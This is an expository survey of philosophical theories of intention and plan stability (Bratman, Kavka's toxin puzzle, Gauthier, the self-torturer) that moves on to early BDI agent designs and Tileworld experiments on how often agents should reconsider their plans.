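Cognitivists hold that people can't intend to do something without believing they will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, defend a strong version, on which intending to do something is the same as believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On this view, a traveller who decides to fly on Sunday has formed a belief that she will, based on her reasons for flying. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, lists David Velleman and Kieran Setiya among those who identify intentions with beliefs, and Bratman and Sarah Paul among those who deny that an intention even requires such a belief. Clark's position is between the two.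 He thinks that anyone who intends to act also believes that they will, but that the belief isn't part of the intention.

Bratman requires a rational agent's intentions to be consistent with her beliefs, which is weaker than any of these claims about what an intention involves. Suppose the traveller intends to phone her husband from the cab but knows that she often forgets such things. On Bratman's view, she can intend to call without a settled opinion about whether she will, but she would be irrational to keep the intention if she believed that she couldn't call or would certainly forget. A cognitivist has to say either that she believes she will call, despite her record, or that she intends something less, such as trying to remember.

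Cognitivism explains why plans must be consistent. If intentions are beliefs, the traveller who plans both to take the limousine and to see her friend has contradictory beliefs about her afternoon. It explains means-end coherence less well. Suppose she believes that she will fly, and that she will fly only if she arranges transport now, but she doesn't arrange it. Her beliefs conflict only if she notices that she hasn't. If she wrongly thinks she has booked a cab, her beliefs are consistent but her plan is still incomplete.

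Cognitivism and Bratman's theory require different self-models. For a cognitivist, adopting a plan always adds a prediction to the planner's self-model. This prediction comes from deciding, whereas a sophisticated planner predicts first and then decides. For Bratman, the self-model can leave open whether the planner will act, as long as it doesn't predict failure.

But leaving the question open may not be enough for choosing well. In Safe and Start, starting is the better choice only if the planner is more likely than not to continue. A planner with no idea how likely that is could intend to continue without being inconsistent, but couldn't tell whether to start. The traveller's husband also needs to estimate how likely she is to be on the plane before he drives to meet her. Bratman's condition makes it easier to have a plan, but planners and the people around them still need forecasts when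 something of value depends on the plan.

### Reasons out of nothing

In the 1987 book, Bratman raised a difficulty that he called bootstrapping. Suppose the traveller foolishly decides to walk to the airport with two heavy suitcases. If deciding to do something gave her a reason to do it, she could make a foolish act more reasonable just by deciding on it. Bratman suspected that the idea of intrinsic stability fails for this reason.

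Bratman replied in 1992 that intentions provide framework reasons, which affect what options a planner should consider. These differ from the reasons that desires and beliefs provide. The traveller's plan to see her friend gives her reason to leave the limousine out of her deliberation, but it adds nothing to the merits of the cab. Framework reasons have force because planning benefits her overall. Bratman's argument also requires that she had good reason to form the intention, so a foolish decision doesn't become reasonable merely because she never reopened it.

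A decision can also lead to ordinary reasons. Once the traveller has bought a nonrefundable ticket, changing her mind will cost her the fare. Bratman calls this the snowball effect. The reason comes from the purchase, not from the decision alone, so even a planner that respects separability will take the lost fare into account.

Later critics questioned whether the demands that plans be consistent and coherent have any authority of their own. Bratman names Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny as the main sceptics, and takes from Kolodny the worry that consistency and coherence are mere "psychic tidiness". A sceptic can agree that the traveller who plans on both the limousine and her friend has made a mistake. But the sceptic can hold that the mistake is letting her friend down, and see no reason to care that her plans are also untidy.

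Showing that planning is generally useful doesn't fully answer the sceptic because, as Smart pointed out, a rule can be good in general without justifying a particular act that follows it. Bratman (2017) concedes this in *Rational Planning Agency*. He still thinks people have pragmatic reasons to be planners, but says these reasons need a supplement to explain why the demands of planning have force in the particular case.

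### Governing oneself over time

The supplement is self-governance, and Bratman (2017) asks what it requires of planners over time in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, an essay for his 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*. People govern themselves at a given moment when their choice fits their standpoint, meaning where they stand on the practical questions they face. Governing themselves over time requires this fit at each relevant moment, so Odysseus, tied to the mast, manages himself successfully but does not govern himself while the Sirens sing.

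On Bratman's view, governing yourself over time requires governing yourself at each moment and also keeping your intentions connected from one moment to the next. He takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Suppose the man thinks the options can't be compared, so that neither is better and they aren't equally good. He decides to stay, then changes his mind and leaves, with no new reason. Each choice fits something he values, so he governs himself both times. But by switching plans he breaks the links between his earlier and later intentions, and to that extent he fails to govern himself over time.

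To explain why these links matter, Bratman used the account of joint action from his book *Shared Agency* (2014). When two people do something together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intention, and they make their detailed plans fit together. The traveller's intentions on Sunday morning and Sunday evening connect in much the same way. In the morning she intends to catch the flight by way of what she will intend that evening, and in the evening she takes the cab as a way of carrying out the morning's plan. The earlier intention can influence the later one but not the reverse, as with generations of builders working on one cathedral.

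Bratman preferred this comparison to McClennen's idea of a bargain between successive selves, since the earlier self is no longer around to respond if the later one breaks the agreement. The comparison also brings back some self-prediction. In his model, the traveller expects in the morning that she will still have the intention that evening if things go as she foresees, and that she will act on it if she still has it. Bratman offered these conditions as sufficient for a robust form of self-governance, and didn't claim that every intention requires them.

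Temptation is harder to explain. Suppose the traveller resolves on Sunday morning to have one glass of wine with her friend and leave at six. By six she judges that it would be better to open another bottle and fly on Monday, though she knows that on Monday she will regret it. If she leaves, she acts against her present judgment and so seems not to govern herself at that moment. If she stays, she abandons her plan and fails to govern herself over time. (Bratman's own case is a party with too much wine.)

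In an earlier essay, *Temptation Revisited*, Bratman argued that a resolution can sometimes represent where a person stands better than her present judgment does, so she can keep it against that judgment and still be self-governing. By 2017 he thought this explanation didn't apply widely enough. He proposed instead that people who govern themselves over time also care about doing so for its own sake. At six, this concern gives weight to the traveller's resolution and shifts her standpoint. Since she evaluates her options by what matters to her, her evaluation can shift too. If it does, she judges it better to leave, so leaving accords with her present judgment.

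The same idea gives a rough answer to Strotz, who thought it irrational to follow a plan that is no longer the best. At time 1 in Safe and Start, quitting is worth 1 more than continuing. If the planner values governing itself over time at more than 1, it prefers to continue, but only because it earlier planned to. If it values self-governance at only a half, it quits. Bratman accepts this result, since he thinks other concerns can outweigh self-governance. So at time 0, a planner relying on self-governance must predict how much it will care about it at time 1, much as a planner that sets itself a fine must know how large the fine has to be.

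The bootstrapping problem partly remains, because adopting a plan does add weight to following it. Bratman replies that people have good reason to want to govern their own lives over time, but no such reason to want tidy minds. He also argues that anyone able to plan and govern themselves in this way is under rational pressure to care about doing so. A sceptic who doesn't feel that pressure will find the defence weaker. Bratman calls his conclusion a modest plan conservatism. It is modest because the concern for self-governance favours a plan only if the planner's standpoint, including that concern, supports carrying it out and the planner would not later regret having done so. Bratman had developed the no-regret condition earlier, in response to Kavka's toxin puzzle.

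## 1983 to 2012: The toxin puzzle and the limits of keeping a plan

Bratman and McClennen both think that having a plan can make it rational to do something the planner would otherwise not do. They disagree about a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983, in which a planner gains by intending to do something and loses by doing it.

### A million dollars for an intention

In Kavka's puzzle, an eccentric billionaire shows the planner a vial of toxin that causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, the planner intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. The offer is strange because the money will reach the planner's account hours before the time for drinking, and the planner may then change its mind (terms quoted in Mele 1992, *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*). Kavka also ruled out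 tricks such as arranging a penalty for not drinking or hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

Suppose that the million is worth 100 to the planner and the illness costs it 1.

| At midnight | Drinks in the afternoon | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to drink | 99 | 100 |
| Does not intend to drink | −1 | 0 |

The billionaire pays the million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink the toxin the next afternoon. By the afternoon the planner either has the money or doesn't, and either way it does better by 1 if it doesn't drink. Backward induction starts from that choice, so a planner that knows its own preferences predicts at midnight that it will not drink. A rational planner can't intend to do what it believes it will not do, so it fails to form the intention and gets 0, although it would gladly have drunk the toxin for a net gain of 99.

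The planner can't solve the puzzle by intending to drink while expecting to change its mind, because a planner that expects to change its mind doesn't intend to drink. It might sincerely intend to drink, change its mind the next day and end up with 100, but it can't plan to do so.

In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) separates three questions the puzzle raises: whether the planner can form the intention to drink the toxin, whether it is rational to form it, and whether it is rational to drink. Usually the reasons for intending to do something are just the reasons for doing it. Here the planner has an excellent reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink.

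Unlike in the choice between Safe and Start, the planner's preference does not shift here. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, the planner would rather not drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that superstition might help some people form the intention. Someone who fears that taking the money without drinking would jinx them may be confident enough that they will drink to intend to do so, but nobody can plan to rely on such a fear.

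### The farmer who is moving to Florida

Gauthier (1994) raised a similar problem in *Assure and Threaten*, using a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers would each do better harvesting together than alone. Farmer A's crops ripen next week and farmer B's a week later. A is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, doesn't care about B and is a poor liar. Once B has helped, A would only lose by helping in return. B can see this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone.

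To get B's help, A must sincerely assure B that he will return it, which he can't do if he believes that he will have sufficient reason not to. Gauthier imagined an objector who suggests that the weight of A's reasons could change, so that A cares most about the whole exchange this week and about the burden of helping later. Gauthier replied that A would foresee the change and so couldn't be sincere now. The objector then suggests that A should talk himself into the false belief that returning help is rational. Gauthier thought this exposed the flaw in the objector's view, which implies that a rational person must sometimes become irrational to do well.

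Gauthier proposed to assess ways of deliberating instead of single acts. In his view, the best way of deliberating is the one that makes a person's life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. If A's way of deliberating leads him to honour assurances, he can give them, and B will help. Gauthier concluded that it is rational for A to help in return, even though at that point A would do better not to.

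Gauthier then needed to say which assurances a person should honour. He proposed comparing keeping the assurance with never having given it. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50. The buyer should pay, because the object is worth $100 to them and they are better off than if they had made no offer. If people had to honour only the assurances it was rational to give, this buyer could refuse to pay, and sellers would avoid such buyers. Someone who carelessly promised to attend a trivial meeting, and then realised that they needed the time to prepare for an important interview, can break the promise because they would have done better not to make it. A rule of honouring every assurance would require them to attend.

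Under this test, a planner should keep a plan if, when the time comes to act, it expects to be better off keeping the plan than if it had never adopted it. In the toxin puzzle, drinking after the money has arrived brings 99, while a planner that had never formed the intention would have 0, so the planner should drink. Since it can predict this at midnight, it can form the intention and get paid. If the billionaire's bank collapsed overnight and the money never arrived, drinking would bring −1 instead of 0, and the planner could choose not to drink.

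McClennen agreed that drinking is rational. According to the encyclopedia, both philosophers think a planner who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. The plan also meets McClennen's condition of mutual gain, because the planner prefers 99 to 0 both at midnight and in the afternoon.

Gauthier once defended a stronger view. Parfit (2001) illustrates it with a person who becomes disposed to ignore threats so that nobody will bother to make them. A bully, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the person hands over a coconut. Gauthier accepted that it would be rational to ignore the threat and die, because the person could expect the disposition to be the best one to have. He later held that acting on such a disposition is rational only if people have reason to believe that acquiring it did make their lives go better, so the person could rationally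 give in.

Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that the defence of drinking fails because a rational intention doesn't make the intended act rational. Gauthier can reply that, on his view, the intention and the act are both rational because the way of deliberating that leads to them is rational. But this requires the planner to judge an act by the value of a general procedure even when the planner can see that the act itself brings only a day of illness. Many philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable and count the puzzle as evidence against Gauthier and McClennen.

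### How it will look afterwards

Bratman set out his answer in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998). He accepted what Holton calls the linking principle, that planners shouldn't form an intention if they believe they should rationally abandon it when the time comes to act. If rational planners always follow their ranking at the time of action, this principle leads to sophisticated choice. If they instead follow the ranking they had when they made the resolution, they can resist temptation, but Holton objects that this makes them "like a machine that is locked into the plan".

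Bratman proposed that planners should also consider how they will see the matter when the plan is over. His no-regret condition has two parts:

- If the planner kept to the plan, it would be glad of this at the plan's end.
- If the planner abandoned the plan, it would regret this at the plan's end.

*Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) applied the idea to a diner who wants to work after dinner and adopts a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. During dinner, the diner values a second glass more highly than refraining, just this once. Bratman thought that a policy creates a presumption in favour of following it, but that a clear present preference would normally override the presumption. To deny this would be "policy worship", a version of the rule-worship that Smart criticised. But this diner knows that they would later regret the second glass and be glad to have refused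 it. Planners normally identify with how they will see things later, so this knowledge undermines the preference for the second glass, and the presumption stands.

The planner in the toxin puzzle fails both parts of the condition. If it drank, it would later regret a day of illness that gained it nothing, and if it didn't drink, it would have no regrets. It should therefore abandon the plan in the afternoon, and so, by the linking principle, it can't rationally form the intention to drink at midnight. Bratman accepts that the planner doesn't get the million.

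Bratman's no-regret condition does help in the choice between Safe and Start, because it gives the planner a reason to continue, which his habits of reconsideration did not. At time 2, a planner that quit has already had its 6 and could now have been receiving 10. It will wish it had continued, even if it counts the past 6 at full value, whereas a planner that continued will be glad it did.

Under Gauthier's test, a planner compares keeping the plan with never having adopted it, so it must know what it would have done without the plan. Bratman's condition depends on how the planner will look back on the plan, so the planner must know how it will feel once the plan is over and whether that feeling will last.

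Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, agrees that the condition separates temptation from the toxin puzzle but asks why regret should matter. Any act can turn out badly for reasons nobody foresaw, so planners can't require that they will never regret what they do. Hinchman thinks the regret that matters is regret at having been irrational.

Holton objects that a planner can have good reason to keep a commitment that fails Bratman's condition. In his example, Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. Everyone, including Yuri, can see that he should choose one and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking his commitment, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad that he kept it.

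### One episode or two

The philosopher Johanna Thoma analyses a case of temptation in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017). A viewer likes to watch an episode of a television show during her coffee break. Before starting, she prefers watching one episode to watching none, and watching none to watching two and leaving her work unfinished. After the first episode, she prefers two to one and one to none. After the second, her original ranking returns.

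A naive viewer watches two episodes. A sophisticated viewer predicts that she would go on to the second, and because she prefers none to two, she watches nothing. At every stage she prefers one episode to none, so she does worse by her own standards. Abstaining is a form of precommitment in which she gives up the first episode to stop herself from watching the second.

Gauthier's test seems to solve the problem. If the viewer resolves to watch one episode, she can see after the first that keeping the resolution leaves her with one episode, and that she would have watched none if she had never made it. She still prefers one to none, so she should stop.

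Thoma argues that this doesn't work, because the viewer's preferences change, unlike the farmers'. Farmer A can judge by a fixed standard which way of deliberating is best. After the first episode, the viewer's preferences favour a way of deliberating that lets her watch the second. Gauthier later pointed out that tempted people often still have sensible preferences about similar future occasions. The viewer may want a second episode today but only one tomorrow. Thoma replies that, by the viewer's present preferences, the best rule makes an exception today.

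Thoma also rejects McClennen's argument from cooperation between successive selves. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. Suppose farmer A takes a break from harvesting and returns to find that B has finished the field without being asked. A may owe B something by ordinary social norms, but not returning the help would serve his own aims. If the selves are one person who has changed her mind, she no longer wants what the resolution was meant to secure. Similarly, it would be odd for A to insist on helping with B's harvest after B had decided he would rather work alone.

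Thoma suggests that a preference can misrepresent what a person cares about. If the viewer cares about her work throughout, her wish for a second episode is a mistake, and she has good reason to stop whether or not she resolved to. But the earlier preference is sometimes the mistaken one, as in the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural and asks for one during labour. Thoma leaves resolutions one role, in cases where what the viewer cares about allows either ranking. Sticking to one ranking then keeps her from watching nothing, which is worse than watching one episode on either ranking.

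This criticism doesn't apply to the toxin puzzle, because the planner's preferences are constant. Gauthier can therefore rely on a fixed standard there, even though most people reject his conclusion in that case.

Holton's defence of resisting temptation depends on refusing to reconsider resolutions. Temptation can distort judgment, so people who reopen a resolution while tempted are likely to decide to give in. Like Bratman, Holton defends a habit of leaving such questions closed. The viewer who switches off after one episode without asking herself whether to go on never judges that she should watch another, so she doesn't act against her own judgment. Hinchman calls this approach purely pragmatic and thinks it requires too little. The habit may be useful, but he wants to know why the tempted person should accept the authority of a decision she would now reject.

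### A thousand steps, each too small to feel

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, raised a problem in which the planner has too many opportunities to deviate. A man wears a device that applies an electric current to his body at settings from 0 to 1,000. Adjacent settings feel the same to him, but the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings, then must decide whether to move up by one. He receives $10,000 for each step up and can never permanently go back.

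The self-torturer prefers every setting to the one below it, because he gets more money and feels no difference. Yet he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, because no fortune would make up for a life of agony. If he follows his preference each week, he ends up with $10 million and would give it all back to be free of the pain. His preferences don't change over time, but they are circular, so he can't rank the settings from best to worst.

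Backward induction gives him a strange answer. Suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are no more than 100 apart, and otherwise the lower. From any setting between 900 and 999, he would go on to 1,000. At 899, he would foresee ending up 101 settings higher, so he would stop. From settings 799 to 898, he would go on to 899, and at 798 he would stop. Continuing down to 0 shows that a sophisticated self-torturer would stop at 91, with $910,000. But if the dial went up to 1,050, the same reasoning would have him stop at 40, so his choice would depend on settings he has no intention of going near.

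The most common solution, according to White (2017), is to adopt a reasonable plan about when to stop and then keep to it. Suppose the man plans to stop at 50. Bratman's no-regret condition supports keeping to the plan because, if preferring 51 were enough to make him revise it, similar preferences would take him to 52 and eventually to a setting he would regret. But if he went to 51 and stopped, he would gain $10,000 and regret nothing. The condition therefore applies only if he predicts that one revision will lead to many more.

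Gauthier's test also depends on predicting what the man would have done without a plan. If he would have gone to 1,000, stopping at 50 is clearly better. If he would have reasoned his way to 91, which he prefers to 50, the test doesn't support keeping the plan.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), Tenenbaum and Raffman reject the assumption that the self-torturer needs a plan. They first criticise attempts to find a step at which the extra pain outweighs the money. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had suggested that he could record how often he describes each setting as slightly or moderately painful. Since the first and last settings feel different, the frequencies must change somewhere, and the changes are evidence of small increases in pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the case of a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance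 of causing cancer. If the pleasure is the same each time, no cigarette is worse than the one before. Standard theory then permits smoking every cigarette or none, but not, for example, smoking a few and quitting.

They argue instead that a rational person can treat a choice differently when it belongs to a series. Barry has chronic back pain as severe as one of the self-torturer's higher settings. He can reasonably accept $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. But the self-torturer, who knows that more offers will follow, must refuse one before the end. Treating the two choices differently violates separability, since both men face the same pain and the same money. A self-torturer with amnesia, who forgot his earlier choices and expected no further ones, would be reasonable to move up each time, even though he would end up in agony.

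Many ordinary projects have the same structure. Someone writing a book could skip any one hour of work and still finish, but would never finish if they skipped every hour in which they preferred to do something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of a person who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never matters, but the person must stop in time to write the memo. On their view, having a project like this permits people to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and they must use the permission often enough to complete the project. The person browsing may decide in advance when to stop, but doesn't have to.

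In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that their argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer. He compares these cases to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap. If the self-torturer's puzzle is only a version of that paradox, it gives no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White finds both the planning approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete.

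Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, shows that a rule based only on preferences can rule out the worst outcomes if it applies to the whole series. Option A covers option B if A is preferred to B and to everything that B is preferred to. The rule forbids ending up with a covered option. With the preferences supposed above, 0 covers every setting from 201 up, and the man may stop anywhere from 0 to 200. To stop there he must refuse at least one step that he would prefer to take, but the rule doesn't single out a stopping point, so he needs a plan no more than he does on Tenenbaum and Raffman's view.

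### Closing a question and overriding a preference

| Case | Sophisticated planner | Keep the plan if it beats never having had it | Keep the plan if breaking it would bring regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin | Can't form the intention, gets no money | Drink | Don't drink, so no money |
| Temptation | Watches nothing | Stop after one episode | Stop after one episode |
| Self-torturer | Stops at a point that depends on the top setting | Stop as planned, if he would otherwise have gone too far | Stop as planned, if one revision would lead to many |

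A planner can resist some temptations just by not reconsidering its plan, because it would turn against the plan only if it reconsidered. The viewer who doesn't ask herself whether to watch a second episode may never form a settled preference for it. But in Thoma's version, she already prefers the second episode when the first one ends, so to stop there she must stick to her resolution despite her present preference.

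The self-torturer has to decide every week whether to go up another setting, so he can't settle the question for good. To stop at any tolerable setting, he has to refuse a step that he prefers to take, and a plan is one way to make sure he does.

Of the three, only the toxin puzzle requires the planner to plan an act it has never wanted to perform for its own sake. At midnight, before making any plan, the planner already prefers not to drink, so it can't prevent that preference by refusing to reconsider. A planner that knew it never reopened its plans could predict that it would drink, and could get the money. But the habits of reconsideration that Bratman defends would not protect this plan, because by the afternoon the planner can plainly see that it would do better to pour the toxin away.

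## 1988 to the 2000s: Computer agents that commit to plans

Bratman worked out part of his account of reconsideration with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two artificial intelligence researchers at SRI International in California. A person can have a habit of not reconsidering plans without being able to describe it, but a programmer who wants a machine to have the same habit must specify which events reopen a plan. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) sketched a design for doing this.

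They thought existing approaches overlooked the time that thinking takes. Decision theory assumes the agent already has a list of options to weigh. Planning programs of the time worked out how to reach a goal, but most assumed nothing would change until the plan was ready. In practice, the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the facts it started from are out of date.

### The plan store, the filter and the override

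The design has a plan library of recipes, which are the agent's beliefs about which actions produce which effects under which conditions. It separately stores the plans the agent has adopted, and the agent is committed only to these.

Suppose the agent has adopted a plan to read a certain book today. A component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways of filling in the plan, such as buying the book or borrowing it from a library. It can do this at any time, but must do so before the plan would fail for lack of detail. When the agent notices a change in its surroundings, another component, the opportunity analyser, proposes options, including ways to avoid a new threat.

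Each proposed option then goes through the compatibility filter, which drops options that conflict with the adopted plans. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options, and its decision becomes a new intention in the plan store.

The filter saves time only if it is much quicker than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggested having it check only whether two actions clash in time and place, which a computer can do efficiently. They accepted that a quick filter might be "leaky", letting through options that conflict with a plan, or "clogged", blocking options that don't. The filter also blocks fewer options when plans leave details open. An agent that plans to spend all its cash at lunch can't also plan to pay cash for the book, but it can still plan to buy the book, because it could use a credit card.

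The filter override runs alongside the filter and holds a set of conditions under which the agent should consider an option that conflicts with a plan. If such an option meets one of these conditions, the agent deliberates about whether to switch to it or keep the plan. Otherwise, the agent keeps the plan without comparing the two.

### Rosie repairs a terminal

Bratman and colleagues called an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't. They illustrated both with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a blank screen by replacing the picture tube and brings a new tube along.

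| What Rosie finds | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Caution pays, because a tube costs far more |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | Caution doesn't pay, because deliberating cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | Caution doesn't pay |
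| A spare tube of another type, worse than its own | Carries on | Boldness pays |
| A slightly better spare, and an easy comparison | Carries on | Boldness doesn't pay |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would delay important work | Carries on | Boldness pays |

In the last case, Rosie uses the worse of two tubes and would have chosen the other if it had stopped to think. The paper doesn't count this as a design fault, because thinking and then switching would have been worse overall than going ahead.

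An ideal agent would deliberate only when doing so led to a change that was worth the time. The authors argued that nobody can build one, because an agent that reconsidered only when it would end up switching for good reason could skip the deliberation and switch. The designer therefore has to accept some mistakes. An override that prevents more needless deliberation will tend to miss more worthwhile changes, and vice versa. Rosie should usually reconsider replacing an expensive tube when it finds an alternative, but it should usually ignore a second type of tube that differs little from the first.

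In a footnote they suggested that the agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it spends too much time on fruitless deliberation and lowering them when it misses too many opportunities. The first problem would be easier to identify, because the agent can detect when deliberation has changed nothing. But it never evaluates the options it ignores, so it would need another way to detect missed opportunities.

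### When to drop an intention

Bratman and colleagues left open how the agent should monitor its plans as its beliefs change. Other researchers tried to state in formal logic when an agent may give up an intention. The best known early attempt is by Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, which appeared in 1990. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it meets three conditions:

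- It has the goal that p will become true at some later time.
- It believes that p is not true now.
- It will not drop the goal until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

They defined intending an action as having a persistent goal of doing it after believing, just beforehand, that one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out success by accident. Someone who intends to press a button and then leans on it without noticing hasn't carried out the intention.

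This commitment is strong, but Cohen and Levesque also defined a version that lets the agent drop the goal if another specified condition holds. The traveller who intends to fly home because her husband needs her there could drop the intention if she learned that he no longer did.

Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) followed Bratman in treating intention as a state in its own right rather than defining it through beliefs and goals. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working BDI system was PRS, which Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987.

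In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the future branches like a decision tree. The branches within one possible world are the agent's choices, and uncertainty about chance events becomes uncertainty about which world the agent is in. An agent can have a goal only if it believes that at least one branch leads to it, but it doesn't have to believe that it will take that branch.

This avoids a strange result in Cohen and Levesque's logic, where each possible world has a single future and an agent's goals include anything it believes is inevitable, such as the sun rising. It also lets an agent intend to have a tooth filled without intending the pain, even if it believes that fillings always hurt.

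Rao and Georgeff used the logic to define three commitment strategies. The third column of the table shows how they apply to Safe and Start, assuming that the agent initially intended to continue and that its goals at time 1 follow its new preference for quitting.

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | At time 1 of Safe and Start |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has achieved what it intended | Continues |
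| Single-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or no longer believes it is possible | Continues |
| Open-minded | It believes it has achieved it, or no longer has it as a goal | Quits |

In symbols, the rule for blind commitment is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ)]

Here ◇φ means that φ is true at some point in the future, "inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one branch, U means "until", and BEL(φ) means that the agent believes φ. The single-minded rule replaces BEL(φ) with BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ). The open-minded rule also replaces the second BEL with GOAL.

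A further axiom requires an agent to eventually give up every intention, which stops it from putting things off forever. Together with blind commitment, it implies that the agent will eventually believe it has achieved whatever it intended. This is a weakness because a blindly committed robot that intends to repair a destroyed terminal can satisfy the axioms only by coming to believe, falsely, that it has repaired it. A single-minded agent can drop the intention when it learns that the terminal has been destroyed.

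The single-minded agent resembles McClennen's resolute planner because it continues at time 1 even though it would now rather quit. But the logic describes the agent's behaviour without showing that the behaviour is rational, so it doesn't answer Strotz's objection that a planner has no reason to follow a plan merely because it was once the best. The agent also doesn't distinguish good reasons for stopping from bad ones. If Rosie is single-minded about replacing the tube, it will do so even after finding the contrast turned down, because replacing the tube is still possible. If it is committed only to fixing the screen, it can turn up the contrast instead. Rao and Georgeff allow for combinations, such as an agent that is open-minded about its ends but won't reconsider the means once it has chosen them.

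### Testing bold and cautious agents

To find out how much commitment helps, researchers needed an environment where they could control how quickly things changed. In 1990, Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent pushes tiles into holes and avoids obstacles. Filling a hole earns points, but holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while the agent is working. If the agent stops to plan, the hole it was heading for may disappear.

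In 1991 David Kinny and Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents by their boldness, the number of plan steps an agent carried out before reconsidering. The boldest agents finished each plan before reconsidering, and the most cautious reconsidered after every step. An agent's effectiveness was the share of available points it earned. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they noticed sooner that a plan had failed or that a better hole had appeared. Shorter planning times also favoured caution.

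Pollack later ran a larger experiment with a richer version of Tileworld. The original gave agents little to deliberate about, because filling holes was the only goal and every way of filling a hole earned the same score. In the new version, agents also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles, and they earned a higher score for matching a tile's shape to the hole.

Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports an experiment that combined 14 degrees of commitment with 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed stopped to weigh every change it noticed. Each combination ran 51 times, for 80,000 units of simulated time per run.

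More committed agents tended to be more effective. The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed at every rate of change, but the difference was statistically significant only at the nine rates between the slowest and the fastest. The gap was modest, at most about 0.1, when the highest scores were about 0.65. Beyond a certain point, more commitment brought no further improvement.

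The advantage of commitment was largest when the world changed at a moderate rate, and smaller when it changed more slowly or more quickly. Pollack attributed this to two opposing effects. A faster world presents more options, so an agent that ignores most of them saves more thinking time. But in a faster world the agent can complete only a small share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

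In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, cautious agents could outperform more committed ones, while in Pollack's the value of commitment fell but never became negative. The studies used different versions of Tileworld and different ways of making an agent committed, so their results don't directly contradict each other. One possible explanation for the difference is that deliberation took longer in Pollack's richer world, which would put cautious agents at a greater disadvantage.

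These results support Bratman's claim that leaving plans alone can benefit an agent even when it sometimes leads to a worse choice. They are less helpful for deciding how committed an agent should be, because the best level of commitment depends on the environment and on how quickly the agent thinks.

### Calculating when to reconsider

A fixed degree of boldness suits an environment only while the environment's rate of change stays about the same. In the early 2000s, researchers began to build agents that decide as they go whether to act or deliberate.

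One method compares the points an agent can expect to gain by deliberating with the points it would lose. Suppose an agent is pushing a tile towards a hole worth 10 points. It estimates a 10% chance that a hole worth 30 has opened nearby, and stopping to look would lose it 1 point. Looking gains 2 points on average (10% of the extra 20), so the agent should look. In a world that changed more slowly, the chance might be only 2%. The average gain would then be 0.4 points, and the agent should keep going. The same agent is cautious in one world and bold in another without anyone changing its settings. Looking can also lose more points in a fast-changing world, since the first hole may vanish in the meantime.

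Another method treats reconsidering a plan as an action. The designer writes the problem as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability and reward of each result of each action in each state. Solving the model in advance determines the states in which the agent should reconsider. The agent then needs less computation while acting, but the method works only if the model's probabilities are roughly right.

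These methods only estimate what deliberation would lead to, so they can't reproduce the ideal agent that Bratman and colleagues ruled out. A more recent philosophical proposal tries to reduce the calculation further. On this view, an agent should reopen a plan when a conflicting option looks valuable enough on some feature that the agent can check with almost no effort. Rosie, for example, could compare the price of a new tube with the price of an alternative before working out which repair would be best overall.

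### Stability as a by-product

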